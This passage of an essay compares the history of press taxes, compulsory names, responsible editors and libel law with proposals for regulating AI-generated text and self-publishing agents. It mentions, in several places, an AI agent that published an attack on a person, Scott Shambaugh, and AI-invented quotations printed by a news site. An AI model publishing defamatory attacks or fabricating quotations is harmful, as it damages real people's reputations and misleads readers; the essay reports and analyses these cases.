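Prison didn't deter every seller. *A Study in Working Class Radicalism in the 1830s*, a review of Patricia Hollis's book on these papers, describes one who gave his name on his eighth arrest as "King of the Unstamped". A Victim Fund supported the families of jailed sellers, according to The Peel Web. In 1834 a jury decided that the *Poor Man's Guardian* was not a newspaper under the Act, so people had been jailed for selling a legal publication. In a later case against Hetherington and John Cleave, officials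 raided the premises of either the *Guardian*'s printer or an illegal competitor and took the type and presses (Hansard's *Unstamped Publications Seizures*).

In 1834 the MP John Roebuck estimated that the illegal unstamped papers sold 130,000 copies a week, and a year later a magazine estimated 200,000. *The Times*, the leading daily, was selling about 10,000 copies a day, or 60,000 a week. The legal papers used about 36 million stamps a year, or roughly 690,000 a week. On these estimates, the unstamped papers sold two to three times as many copies as *The Times* but less than a third as many as all the legal papers combined.

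Spartacus Educational's *Poor Man's Guardian* makes the bolder claim that in 1835 the *Guardian* and the *Police Gazette* sold more copies in a day than *The Times* did in a week. British Newspaper Archive's *On this day* puts the *Guardian* at 20,000 copies a week, so the *Police Gazette* would have needed more than 40,000. That is possible, because in 1836 government agents seized 40,000 copies of one issue of a radical paper before the printers had finished the run.

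### What happened when the price fell

In September 1836 the government cut the stamp to a penny but made the law harsher. The bond rose to £400 in London and £300 elsewhere. An MP who supported the cut thought the new enforcement clauses "unnecessarily severe" (Hansard). Together these changes ended the unstamped war. A legal paper no longer cost several times as much as an illegal one, and radical publishers increasingly paid the penny.

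The price of London dailies fell only to 5d or 6d. By the arithmetic above, the lower duty should have taken off nearly 3d, so the owners seem to have kept some of the saving.

Sales still jumped. Publishers bought 53.9 million stamps in 1837, 50% more than before the cut, and 86.5 million in 1848. Quarterly figures read out in the Commons in April 1837 show much the same rise over the first six months (Hansard). Some of the additional copies replaced illegal ones. But sales rose by about 344,000 copies a week in the first full year, far more than the highest estimate of the unstamped press's total sales. At least two-fifths of the increase must therefore have come from other buyers.

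After Parliament abolished the compulsory stamp in June 1855, the number of titles grew too. Britannica counts 107 papers founded from early 1855 that were still publishing at the start of 1857. Eighty-one were outside London, mostly in towns that had never had a newspaper, and nearly a third of the new papers cost a penny. Manchester, Sheffield and Liverpool got their first daily papers. In 1854 *The Times* sold about 51,600 copies a day, against 21,000 for its next five London rivals combined. By the early 1870s the *Daily Telegraph*, at a penny, was selling 200,000, while sales of *The Times* had barely grown.

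The end of the tax wasn't the only cause, since railways, the telegraph and faster presses were also cutting costs in those years. The change also didn't help the workers, whom the campaigners had talked about most. According to Altick, they kept to their Sunday papers and hardly bought a daily for another thirty or forty years.

### Revenue and respectable owners

Supporters of the taxes had a sound argument that the revenue was useful, though it was small. Just before the 1836 cut, the newspaper stamp raised about £523,000 a year, around 7 per cent of the £7.4 million that all stamp duties had brought in during 1833 (Hansard's *Stamp Duties Newspapers*). In its first full year at a penny, it raised £223,000. The revenue gave chancellors a reason to renew the tax even when they had no wish to censor anyone, which helps to explain why this control lasted 143 years, when licensing had lapsed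 several times. By 1855 the sum at stake was about £200,000, and the chancellor told the Commons that collecting it would mean relying on juries whose verdicts were doubtful.

The argument about respectable owners is harder to defend. John Walter, who founded *The Times*, had the money and position that ministers wanted in a publisher, but he still went to Newgate prison for libelling the king's sons. From the mid-1830s, while the stamp and the bonds were both in force, London had a thriving trade in scandal sheets such as *Paul Pry*, some of which made their money from blackmail.

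Officials also chose whom to prosecute. Only the attorney general or the Stamp Office could bring a case, and they left the *Penny Magazine* alone. It was legally as liable for the duty as any radical paper, but a society of reforming Whigs published it to improve the poor. One magistrate, sentencing a boy for hawking a radical paper, advised him to sell the *Penny Magazine* when he got out.

The tax kept competitors out, so the newspaper owners with the most to lose had good reason to like it. In 1855 a peer who opposed repeal pointed out that newspaper proprietors didn't want it either. Others predicted that abolition would "open the floodgates of sedition and blasphemy". But the new penny dailies were middle-class papers full of political reports, and the violent and scandalous weeklies carried on much as before.

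### Email postage and spam filters

Email made sending a message almost free, and by 2003 about half of all email was spam, unsolicited bulk messages, mostly advertisements or frauds. Several people proposed something like a stamp. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested making a sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message. Ordinary users would hardly notice the work, but bulk senders would. Others wanted to charge senders money.

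In theory, email postage could make spam unprofitable while costing ordinary users little. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues reported taking over part of a spam network and tracking almost 350 million advertisements for an online pharmacy. These led to 28 attempted purchases, worth about $2,732 in total. Postage of a hundredth of a cent per email would have cost the spammers about $35,000, while someone sending thirty emails a day would have paid about $1.10 a year. Unlike the newspaper stamp, such a charge would have fallen almost entirely on bulk senders.

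A charge on each email was hard to collect. Mail providers worldwide would have had to start refusing unpaid mail at the same time, and billing people hundredths of a cent costs more than it brings in. Making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message avoids billing, but spammers sent much of their mail from hijacked computers, which would have solved the puzzles for them. In 2004 Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated that puzzles hard enough to stop spam would also stop a significant number of legitimate senders. In 2006 AOL and Yahoo backed a voluntary scheme run by a company called Goodmail, which charged businesses up to a cent a message to get past the filters. Campaign groups objected that free mail would become second-class, and Goodmail closed in 2011.

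The United States tried legislation first. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets businesses email people without their consent if they identify themselves honestly, give a postal address and let recipients opt out. It also overrode stricter state laws, including a California law that would have required consent. The filtering company MX Logic found that about 3 per cent of the unsolicited commercial email it checked in 2004 complied. Spam kept growing and reached almost 90 per cent of all email by 2010. The Act gave prosecutors a way to jail some large spammers, but the honest marketers who followed it had never been the main problem.

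Filters did far more for the people receiving mail. In 2005 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, told Congress that less spam was reaching inboxes and credited better technology. Google now says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam. If half of incoming mail is spam, that leaves about one unwanted message in every thousand delivered. The figure is Google's own, and it can't include spam that nobody recognised. Even so, a filter works rather like postage that only spammers pay, because they must send a thousand messages to get one through.

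Sender authentication makes filters more reliable. Email originally let anyone put any address in the "From" line. The owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) can now publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail and add a digital signature that the receiving provider checks. Spammers can still authenticate a domain they register, but the provider can then track that domain's behavior. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission rejected a national do-not-email list because, without authentication, spammers could have used it as a directory of working addresses.

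Since February 2024 Google has required anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to authenticate them, offer one-click unsubscribing and keep complaints below 0.3 per cent. It reported a 65 per cent fall in unauthenticated messages that year. This removed a common disguise for spam, but doesn't mean spam fell by 65 per cent. Senders below the threshold are exempt from most of these requirements.

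Filters and authentication did not stop people from sending spam, which still makes up nearly half of all email. The largest sudden drop came in November 2008, when internet providers cut off McColo, a California hosting company that served several spam networks. Spam worldwide fell by more than half, then recovered over the following months.

### Caps and fees on AI text

Website owners are better placed than mail providers to set limits, because each controls who can publish on its own site. In September 2023 Amazon limited authors to three new self-published titles a day. That still allows 1,095 a year, more than five times as many as Coral Hart, the romance author with 21 pen names, reportedly released. The limit stops a script from listing hundreds of books overnight, but AI-heavy novels kept gaining sales for years afterward.

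Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has imposed a much tighter limit of six grant applications a year for each lead researcher. It acted after one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round, apparently with AI help. Few researchers had ever needed to submit more than six in a year.

Nee and colleagues' figures for mathematics papers on arXiv suggest that a similar cap there, set at nine papers for the first eight months of 2026, would have affected about one author in 200. A cap of four would have affected about one in 26. Some of those would be professors whose names appear on their students' papers. A cap also does nothing about newcomers. The same figures imply that the number of active authors grew by about a sixth in a year, and most of them submitted only a few papers.

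A flat fee is riskier for poor authors. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine that pays its contributors, closed to submissions in February 2023 after receiving about 500 machine-written stories and 700 human-written ones in under three weeks. Its editor, Neil Clarke, refused to charge for submissions because a fee would shut out legitimate writers who couldn't afford it. When the magazine reopened, it used software to move suspicious stories to the back of the queue.

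Postage suited email because a spam message earned almost nothing. In the Amazon study, however, AI-heavy novels sold on average more than half as many copies as other novels. A listing fee high enough to make most AI-heavy novels unprofitable would do the same to many human-written ones, starting with first novels by unknown authors.

Charging only for repeat submissions avoids some of this. For its 2026 meeting, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence charged $100 for a paper if any of its authors had another under review there, and used the money to support reviewers. A researcher with one paper pays nothing unless a co-author has submitted another.

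Organisations can also stop paying for submissions. The curl project, which develops a widely used program for transferring data, had paid more than $100,000 since 2019 to people who reported security flaws. In 2025 fewer than one report in twenty described a real flaw, and many were AI-generated. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments in January 2026. This took income from skilled researchers who relied on such rewards, but cost unpaid volunteers nothing.

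By the spring, Stenberg said that the junk had almost stopped and that good reports written with AI help were arriving faster than ever. Models had improved in the meantime, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from ending the rewards. A strict cap on reports, meant to keep out junk, would by then have kept out useful ones.

Limits on volume would not have protected Scott Shambaugh, because the agent that attacked him needed only one post. They are also easy to get around unless someone can tell which accounts belong to the same person. The average owner on Moltbook had 88 registered agents, so a limit of one post a day per agent would have allowed that owner 88 posts a day.

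## Who had to answer for an anonymous text?

A website can enforce a cap on posts only if it can tell whose posts they are, and a libel case needs a defendant. Governments have often tried to establish in advance who was responsible by making people put their names on what they printed.

According to Gerland's 1889 article on the criminal liability of editors, *Die strafrechtliche Haftung des verantwortlichen Redakteurs*, German imperial law required the printer's name and town from 1530 and the author's name from 1548. When an offending book turned up, officials were to arrest the seller, the buyer and anyone else holding a copy. They asked each one where it had come from, under torture if necessary, until they reached the author.

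### Printers, owners and signatures

In Britain, proving who had published a newspaper could be hard even when everybody knew, as the failed retrial of Junius's printer had shown. In June 1798 Parliament passed an Act against newspapers published "by persons not known". Printers, publishers and the main owners had to swear to their names and addresses at the Stamp Office and leave a signed copy of every issue there, so a prosecutor could prove publication from the office's files. A year later Parliament required an imprint on nearly all printed matter, with a fine of £20 for each copy without one.

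These rules worked better against printers with a shop to lose than against writers. From 1820 Theodore Hook secretly edited *John Bull*, a Sunday paper that savaged Queen Caroline and her friends. In 1821 the Commons punished the paper for libelling an MP by sending Henry Fox Cooper, who said he was the editor, to Newgate prison, and Hook carried on. Compulsory names also didn't deter people who wanted a fight, such as Hetherington, who printed his own name on the *Poor Man's Guardian*.

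In July 1850 the French Assembly made writers themselves answerable by requiring every newspaper article that discussed politics, philosophy or religion to carry its author's signature. A missing signature carried a 500-franc fine, and a false one could bring a 1,000-franc fine and six months in prison. The law's conservative backers thought an unsigned column carried the authority of the whole newspaper and would lose it once readers saw that one obscure young man had written it. Karl Marx, who opposed the conservatives, agreed about the effect and complained that signatures turned a newspaper from a voice of public opinion into a collection of individual contributions. But signatures also made some journalists famous.

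Congress was more interested in owners, because Americans suspected railways and big companies of secretly controlling newspapers. From 1912, publications that used the cheap second-class postal rate had to mark paid articles as advertisements and, twice a year, print the names of their editors, publishers, owners and main creditors. Publishers sued, and in 1913 the Supreme Court upheld the law as a condition of the postal subsidy. The law still allowed anonymous articles, which probably helped it survive.

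### The German press law of 1874

The German Empire's press law was the fullest attempt to replace censorship with a requirement to name the people responsible for a publication. *Imperial Press Law (May 7, 1874)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives the text in English.

Almost everything printed for distribution had to carry the names and addresses of the printer and publisher (Article 6). Price tags, business cards and ballot papers were exempt. A periodical that appeared monthly or more often also had to name a responsible editor in each issue (Article 7). It could name several if it made clear which part each had edited. The editor had to live in Germany and have full legal capacity and civil rights (Article 8), so there was always someone a court could reach. When distribution began, the publisher had to give the local police a free copy (Article 9).

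Suppose a weekly printed an unsigned article insulting the emperor. Article 20 required the court to punish the responsible editor as the perpetrator, unless special circumstances ruled out the assumption that he was. Article 21 allowed the court to punish for negligence any editor, publisher, printer or distributor it could not convict as a perpetrator or accomplice. The penalty was a fine of up to 1,000 marks or up to a year's confinement. Any of them could avoid punishment by proving that they had taken proper care, or that circumstances had made this impossible. They could also avoid it by naming, before the first judgment, the author or someone earlier in the chain who was within reach of a German court.

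Printers had a reason to know their customers, because naming the author could keep a printer out of jail only if the author was in Germany, in Munich for example rather than Zurich. Gerland traces the rule back to the old searches for authors. When judges could no longer torture a printer into naming the author, German states threatened him with the punishment for the offence itself and let him off if he gave a name.

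The law dealt badly with the common case of an editor who hadn't read the article. The Reichsgericht, the empire's highest court, accepted only extraordinary excuses, such as a serious illness or a typesetter who changed the text without the editor's knowledge. It didn't excuse editors who were voluntarily absent. Nor did it excuse those who couldn't understand the article, or even its language, because the judges thought the rule existed for exactly such cases. Gerland approved. He wrote that some editors deliberately left risky articles unread to avoid responsibility, and he thought only a strict law would make them pay attention.

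He was discussing a book by the jurist Richard Loening, who objected to the court's reading. Loening replied in *Nochmals die strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit des Redakteurs* that Article 20 created only a presumption. The court should assume the editor had knowingly published the article until he disproved it, which he could do even by showing he had been careless. He would then face the lighter penalty for negligence. Loening pointed out that under the Reichsgericht's rule, an editor whose paper printed a state secret while he was on a short holiday would serve at least two years' penal servitude for treason, when his only mistake was failing to appoint a deputy.

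Loening's reading of the law was better. If every careless editor already counted as a perpetrator, the negligence rule would never apply to an editor, and legislators don't usually write penalties that can't be used. But Gerland understood the incentives better, because a light fine for not reading encourages editors not to read.

The disagreement between Gerland and Loening applies almost unchanged to self-publishing agents. The operator of the matplotlib agent claims not to have read the attack on Shambaugh. Gerland would not accept that as an excuse, and Loening would treat it as a failure of supervision. Even Loening considered an editor an accomplice if he left contributions unread because he knew they contained something criminal and didn't want to stop it.

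### Editors hired to go to prison

Some newspapers named an editor who didn't edit but served the sentence when the paper broke the criminal law, for example by insulting someone (Stöber 2025, *Glossar zum Buch »Deutsche Pressegeschichte«*). The German word was *Sitzredakteur*, or sitting editor, from a colloquial expression for being in jail. The newspapers of the Catholic Centre Party hired such editors during the Kulturkampf, Bismarck's conflict with the Catholic Church in the 1870s and 1880s.

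Germany took the idea of the responsible editor from a French law of 1828, which required a newspaper company to name a responsible manager who would supervise the paper and sign a copy of each issue for the authorities. Gerland calls this a kind of private censorship, replacing the state censorship that the government could no longer maintain. The manager answered for everything in the paper, even if he was a straw man who couldn't understand the offending article. French legislators had foreseen the use of straw men and required each manager to own a share of the business and at least a quarter of its security deposit.

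The 1874 law had no such requirement. Under Article 18, a publisher who knowingly let a paper name the wrong person as editor did face a fine of up to 1,000 marks or six months in jail. But according to Gerland, a responsible editor didn't have to edit anything, only agree to appear under that title, and the name could change with every issue. A straw editor who had accepted the risk was therefore arguably the real responsible editor, which made the false-naming offence hard to prove.

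It is hard to say how common the practice was. Stöber gives no numbers, and publishers had good reason not to keep records of a crime. Court statistics don't help much either, since judges convicted the person named in the paper whether or not he had edited it.

The best indirect evidence concerns the Social Democrats, whose newspapers prosecutors pursued most persistently. According to figures quoted in Hall (1974), *By Other Means*, courts sentenced party members to a total of 355 years in prison, more than 78 years of penal servitude and fines of 148,598 marks between 1890 and the summer of 1895. If everyone served the full term, roughly 80 to 90 party members were locked up at any one time. The party had about 60 political newspapers in 1890. However, the figures cover every kind of offence, including perjury and public disorder, and Hall warns that they are minimums.

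Hall's evidence shows that editing such a paper carried a real risk of prison. After the Essen perjury trial of 1895, courts jailed the editors of *Vorwärts*, the party's main newspaper, and two other papers for libelling a prosecution witness. The party press also published the release dates of its prisoners and sometimes urged readers to welcome them at the prison gates. A party that honoured its prisoners could probably find volunteers to serve as nominal editors without always having to pay them.

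The idea spread beyond Germany. In the late nineteenth century, a Japanese editor who had just left prison was hired to sign the *Osaka Asahi*'s editorials because the paper considered him experienced. Russian borrowed the German word, and in *The Little Golden Calf* (1931) Ilya Ilf and Yevgeny Petrov invented Funt, an old man who makes a living by going to jail as the chairman of other people's fraudulent companies. Going to jail on a newspaper's behalf seems to have been a well-known occupation, though probably not the normal arrangement at most newspapers.

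Genuine editors went to prison too. In 1929 the weekly *Die Weltbühne* revealed in an article by Walter Kreiser that the German army was secretly building an air force. In 1931 the Reichsgericht sentenced Kreiser and the editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months each. Kreiser fled to France, but Ossietzky stayed and was in prison from May 1932 until an amnesty freed him that December. Under the responsible-editor rule, a real editor could be punished as easily as someone hired to lend his name, and the punishment did not show that the article was false.

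### Who comes first in the chain

Belgium designed its chain of liability to protect printers. Under Dutch rule, which ended with the revolution of 1830, the authorities had prosecuted anyone they could connect with an offending publication. The constitution of 1831 therefore provided that if the author was known and lived in Belgium, nobody could prosecute the publisher, printer or distributor. Gerland objected that this let even a guilty printer escape, and thought only Belgium's history justified the rule. Several German states had nevertheless copied it before 1874.

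France adopted a different order of liability in 1881. Prosecutors pursued the manager or publisher first, then the author, then the printer, and finally the seller.

| Law | Name required | Who answered first | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1798 | Printer, publisher and main owners | The people registered | A nominal editor, as at *John Bull* |
| Belgium, 1831 | None, but naming the author protected everyone else | The author | Someone else claims to be the author |
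| France, 1850 | Author of each article | The paper's manager, alongside the author | A colleague signs |
| Germany, 1874 | Printer, publisher and responsible editor | The responsible editor | A hired editor |
| United States, 1912 | Editors, publishers, owners and creditors | Nobody, but the paper could lose its postal rate | Owners hide behind other names |

The order matters because the person held liable first has the strongest reason to read the text before it is published. The French rule encouraged managers to act as censors, while the Belgian rule gave printers less reason to check texts as long as they could name a local author. A text by a self-publishing agent has no author a court could punish, so a Belgian-style chain would start with the publisher, and printers and hosts would lose most of the benefit.

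### The case for leaving the name off

Anonymous publishing used to be normal. The book historian James Raven found that roughly four in five new novels published in Britain between 1750 and 1790 didn't name their author. Some of these writers thought it unladylike or ungentlemanly to publish for money, and some feared bad reviews. Most were not hiding from the police. The figure covers only novels, but it shows that readers managed without knowing who had written a book.

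Political writers had stronger reasons to withhold their names. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the 85 *Federalist* essays of 1787–88, which argued for the new American constitution, as "Publius". Their opponents used names such as "Brutus" and "Cato". Benjamin Russell, a Boston printer who supported the constitution, announced during the debate that he would not publish attacks on it unless the writers left their names with him, to be given to anyone who asked. He made no similar demand of essayists on his own side, which shows how easily the power to ask for names can be used against one side of an argument.

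The US Supreme Court relied partly on this history in protecting anonymous leaflets. In *Talley v. California* (1960), Manuel Talley had distributed handbills in Los Angeles calling for a boycott of businesses that wouldn't give equal employment to Black, Mexican and Asian workers. A city ordinance required handbills to carry the names and addresses of the people who wrote, printed and distributed them, and a court fined him $10. The city said it needed the names to trace fraud and libel. The Court struck down the ordinance six to three because it covered every handbill, not just fraudulent or libellous ones. The majority feared that requiring names would expose people to retaliation and deter them from speaking.

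In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some signed only "concerned parents and tax payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving her name off. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the US Supreme Court ruled for her by seven to two, noting that Ohio already had laws against false statements in campaigns. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that anonymity makes wrongdoing easier because it removes accountability. The Court has since been more willing to accept disclosure rules for money spent on election advertising, much as it accepted a requirement that newspapers name their owners in 1913.

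From 2007 South Korea required large websites to check users' real identities before letting them comment. A government study found that the proportion of malicious comments fell only from 13.9 to 13.0 per cent, though it may have missed people who left for foreign sites. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular Korean sites, and a year later the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule.

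All this weighs against requiring everyone who posts to identify themselves, but much less against identifying the operators of self-publishing agents. Talley wanted to say something that could get him fired or worse. An operator who has no idea what the agent will say has no particular message to protect. But a dissident under an authoritarian government might use an agent to write and post a particular message, and a rule that exposed every operator would expose the dissident too.

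The German system partly solved this problem by letting a contributor stay anonymous as long as the editor was prepared to take the punishment. That punishment could be severe, as Ossietzky's imprisonment shows.

### Labels and credentials in 2026

Most new laws require AI content to be labeled as machine-made, but such a label doesn't name who is responsible for the text.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to joining the two. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to disclose that it is AI-generated. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a "natural or legal person" holds editorial responsibility for it. In effect, the EU has brought back the responsible editor as an alternative to a label. But the editor in Article 8 of the 1874 law was an individual who lived in the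 country and could go to jail, while the EU's may be a company. The Act also exempts people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which could cover many hobbyists who run agents at home.

Germany's older rules are stricter in some respects. Under the interstate media treaty of 2020, journalistic websites must name a responsible person who lives in Germany and can be prosecuted without restriction, nearly the same conditions as in 1874. Automated social media accounts that look like a person's must disclose that they are automated.

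Since September 2025, China has required AI services to put visible labels on much of what they generate and to hide further information in the file, including a name or code for the service. Platforms must check for these marks, and users who post AI content must declare it. A user can ask for text without a visible label, but the service must then keep a log for at least six months. Because Chinese platforms also verify their users' identities, officials can often trace a post to a person. This is probably the best system in use for finding an operator, but it would also have identified the people who wrote as Publius.

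California's AI Transparency Act requires AI services with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and build hidden marks into images, video and audio, but it doesn't cover text. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to August 2026. An older state law bans bots that pretend to be human to sell something or influence a vote, but the matplotlib agent wasn't trying to do either. It also never hid that it was an AI, so Shambaugh would have learned nothing new from a label.

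Agent identifiers are meant to supply the missing name. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information such as who is responsible for it and whether it has caused trouble before. Engineers have already built part of this for web traffic. An operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request to a website with the secret key, and the site checks the signature against the published key. That proves the request came from whoever holds the secret key, much as sender authentication does for email. It doesn't reveal who that is, and an agent with a bad reputation can start again with new keys.

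Personhood credentials would instead let people prove to a website that a real person is behind an account without giving a name. Under a 2024 proposal by Steven Adler and colleagues, governments or other trusted bodies would issue each person one digital credential, and different websites couldn't use it to link that person's accounts. Such a credential would have let Moltbook limit posts per person instead of per agent. But the privacy that makes the credential acceptable would also prevent Shambaugh from using it to find someone to sue.

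An obvious weakness is that people can sell the credential. World, a company that issues one after scanning a person's irises, launched in 2023, and news sites soon reported that dealers were offering verified accounts for about $30.

### Could an operator become a new Sitzredakteur?

If the law requires every agent to have a named operator, some people will pay others to be that operator. A company running a thousand agents could register them to students or people in debt and keep the passwords itself. When an agent defamed someone, the victim would win a judgment against a person with no money. Being the named operator would be an easier job than the one newspapers had to offer, because it wouldn't involve going to prison.

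Where the law allows a company to be the editor, one with no assets would serve just as well as a poor individual. It would also be cheaper to replace, since its owners could close it after the first lawsuit and register another.

Some of the old defences still apply. The French rule of 1828 required the manager to own part of the business, so that he had something to lose. A register could require a deposit or insurance from large operators, though such a rule can quickly shut out people without money, as the £300 bonds of 1819 did. Punishing anyone who knowingly registers a false operator would also help, provided that the law defined the operator better than Germany defined the editor. If the operator were simply whoever agreed to be named, a hired name would never be false. The law could instead define the operator as the person who sets the agent running and could stop it, which a court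 can check.

Investigators tracing an agent have an advantage the German police lacked. An article left few traces of who had approved it, and everyone in the office could keep quiet. An agent needs a computer, an account with a model provider or a downloaded model, and usually someone's payment card. Records of who logged in and who changed the instructions would often expose a straw operator. They are less useful against someone who runs a downloaded model at home and uses accounts in other people's names. Even an amateur can scatter the evidence, as the matplotlib operator did by switching between several companies' models.

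People can also become nominal editors without any fraud. If an employer appoints a conscientious reviewer to approve an agent's posts and assigns them 500 a day, the reviewer has less than a minute for each in an eight-hour shift and no time to check facts. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term would fit both this reviewer and the editor in Loening's example who came home from holiday to a treason charge.

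Article 21 suggests a fairer arrangement, because it let anyone in the chain escape punishment by proving they had taken proper care. That would give a good defence to a reviewer who had complained in writing about the workload, but not to the employer who ignored the complaint. Under Gerland's stricter rule, the reviewer would be punished and the employer could hire a replacement.

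## How did the law deal with scandal in the penny press?

The editors of the New York penny papers were publicly known. James Gordon Bennett, who ran the *Herald*, constantly wrote about himself in it, and people knew where his office was. The penny papers therefore show what redress a person could get from a publisher who wasn't hiding.

### Bat-men on the Moon

On 25 August 1835 the *New York Sun* began a series of six articles about discoveries that the astronomer Sir John Herschel had supposedly made at the Cape of Good Hope. Herschel was at the Cape, mapping the southern sky, but the *Sun*'s editor, Richard Adams Locke, apparently invented the rest, including a telescope lens 24 feet across. Locke claimed to be reprinting a Scottish scientific journal, which had closed a few years earlier. The articles described lunar bison, then beavers that walked on two legs, and finally winged people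 who had built temples.

Benjamin Day, the *Sun*'s owner, claimed daily sales of 19,360, the largest in the world. Bennett named Locke as the author within a week. Some historians read a column in the *Sun* on 16 September as an admission, but Day never retracted the articles, and his readers don't seem to have minded much.

Almost nobody had a legal claim. Each reader had lost a few cents, and New York had no general law against false news. Herschel complained in 1837 that people had "pestered" him about the hoax in four languages, but a libel has to damage a person's reputation, and Locke had credited him with the greatest discovery in the history of astronomy. Scott Shambaugh was in a similar position when Ars Technica printed quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him, because invented words that don't discredit the supposed speaker are rarely libellous.

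### The murder of Helen Jewett

The *Herald*'s most famous story did far more damage. On the night of 9 April 1836, someone killed Helen Jewett with a hatchet in the Manhattan brothel where she lived and set fire to her bed. The police arrested Richard Robinson, a young clerk who was one of her regular clients. The historian Patricia Cline Cohen explains in UC Santa Barbara's *Sex and Murder in the City* that most newspapers had thought crime beneath them, while the three or four competing penny papers took different views of the murder to raise sales.

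Bennett visited the room and described the body to his readers, comparing it to a marble statue. He published what he said was an interview with Rosina Townsend, who kept the house, and his rivals accused him of making it up. He first treated Robinson as the killer, but later argued that Robinson was innocent and cast suspicion on the women of the house. The *Sun* insisted that Robinson was guilty. According to American Heritage's *Hard Copy* (2025), a review of Andie Tucher's book on the case, every penny editor in the city claimed to have the true account. They couldn't all have been right, so at least one paper was accusing an innocent person of murder.

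Jewett's family couldn't sue over the stories of her seduction and downfall because a civil libel claim does not cover the dead. Townsend and the other women were alive, but libel law compensates people for the loss of a good name. According to Lovewell History's *Hatchet Job*, a blog post that draws on Cohen's book, the judge at Robinson's trial told jurors to give less weight to witnesses of low character, by which he meant mostly the residents of the house. After that instruction, a libel jury would probably have awarded the women very little.

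Robinson had the best claim for libel because the jury had acquitted him of murder. But truth was a complete defence to a civil suit, so an editor could have tried to prove his guilt to a lower standard than the prosecutor had needed to meet. Library of America (2021) calls the evidence against him overwhelming. Robinson left the city within days of the acquittal.

### Whips and lawsuits

Some people whom Bennett had insulted beat him up. James Watson Webb, a rival editor whose share dealings Bennett had attacked, did so twice in 1836. In 1850 John Graham, whose campaign for district attorney the *Herald* had opposed, horsewhipped Bennett on Broadway with his brothers' help. Coke had justified the law of libel in 1605 as a way to prevent such revenge. Violence of this kind punished editors who were easy to find and whose victims were strong and angry, whether or not the story was false. It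 didn't correct false stories, and Bennett turned Webb's first attack into a comic article.

A rich and stubborn man could sue instead. The novelist James Fenimore Cooper sued a string of editors from 1837 onwards and won most of the cases. In 1842 a jury awarded him $200 against Horace Greeley of the *New York Tribune*, only slightly more than readers of the *Sun* had paid for a single day's papers during the Moon Hoax. Greeley promptly published a mocking account of the trial, and Cooper sued him again.

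Prosecutors did close some papers. In the early 1840s New York's district attorney prosecuted a group of weeklies that sold gossip about brothels and their customers, and most of them soon disappeared. One of the editors, George Wilkes, went to jail, wrote a pamphlet about the conditions there, and in 1845 co-founded the *National Police Gazette*, a crime paper that continued after his death.

### Apologies and careful owners

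In February 1843 Barnard Gregory, who edited a London scandal sheet called *The Satirist*, tried to play Hamlet at Covent Garden. The audience, which included the Duke of Brunswick, a favourite target of the paper, hissed Gregory off the stage. He sued the duke for conspiracy and lost.

The UK Parliament passed a broader reform, the *Libel Act 1843*, that August. It set a penalty of up to three years in prison for demanding money to publish a libel or to hold one back. Most of its other changes concerned publishers who weren't blackmailers.

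Section 6 allowed the accused in a criminal trial to escape conviction by proving that the words were true and that publishing them was for the public benefit. This gave editors who exposed corrupt officials a real defence for the first time, but an editor could still go to jail for exposing a private citizen's old love affair. Pleading truth on weak evidence was risky, because if the plea failed, the judge could treat it as a reason for a heavier sentence.

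Section 2 covered civil suits against newspapers. A publisher could defend himself by pleading that the libel had been printed without actual malice or gross negligence, publishing a full apology at the earliest opportunity, and paying money into court. Editors now had a reason to admit mistakes quickly, whereas before an apology might only have helped the plaintiff. They also had a reason to have stories checked, because gross negligence defeated the defence.

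Section 7 let owners escape criminal conviction for something an employee had published if they proved that they had not authorised or known of the publication, and that it "did not arise from Want of due Care or Caution". When prosecutors charged the owners of a Portsmouth newspaper in the 1870s, the judges disagreed about whether leaving the paper to a competent editor was enough, but the majority thought that it could be. Germany's highest court was much harder on editors who hadn't read an article. The British rule was fairer to owners who had supervised their staff, but it also gave careless owners an incentive to know as little as possible, because they could then claim to have delegated the work.

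Sections 4 to 6 lasted until January 2010, when UK Parliament repealed them along with the crime itself.

### Retraction and correction

American states, lobbied by newspaper owners, went further in rewarding corrections. Minnesota's law of 1887 was typical. Before suing, a person had to tell the newspaper what was false and give it three days to respond. If the paper had made an honest mistake and printed a full retraction as prominently as the original story, the person could recover only actual losses, not the large awards meant to punish a publisher.

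Judges disagreed about whether this was fair. Michigan's supreme court struck down a similar law in 1888, reasoning that a retraction may never reach the people who read the libel, and that a legislature couldn't take away compensation for a ruined reputation. Minnesota's court upheld its own state's law a year later. More than half the states now have a retraction statute of some kind.

German law gave the injured person something different, the right to answer in the same newspaper. Under Article 11 of the 1874 press law, any person or public authority involved could require the responsible editor to print a correction of facts. The translation in German History in Documents and Images sets out the conditions:

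- The sender had to sign the correction, limit it to facts and include nothing punishable.
- The editor had to print it without cuts or insertions, in the next issue still open.
- It had to appear in the same section and the same typeface as the original article.
- It was free up to the length of the original, and the sender paid advertising rates for the excess.

An editor who refused risked a fine of up to 150 marks, and the court would order him to print it anyway. If he had refused in good faith, he still had to print it but was not fined.

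| | British plea of 1843 | American retraction laws | German correction of 1874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the correction | The newspaper | The newspaper | The person concerned |
| Why a publisher would print it | To defeat a lawsuit, along with a payment | To avoid punitive damages | To avoid a fine and a court order |
| What it cost the injured person | The risk of losing the suit | Punitive damages | A letter |

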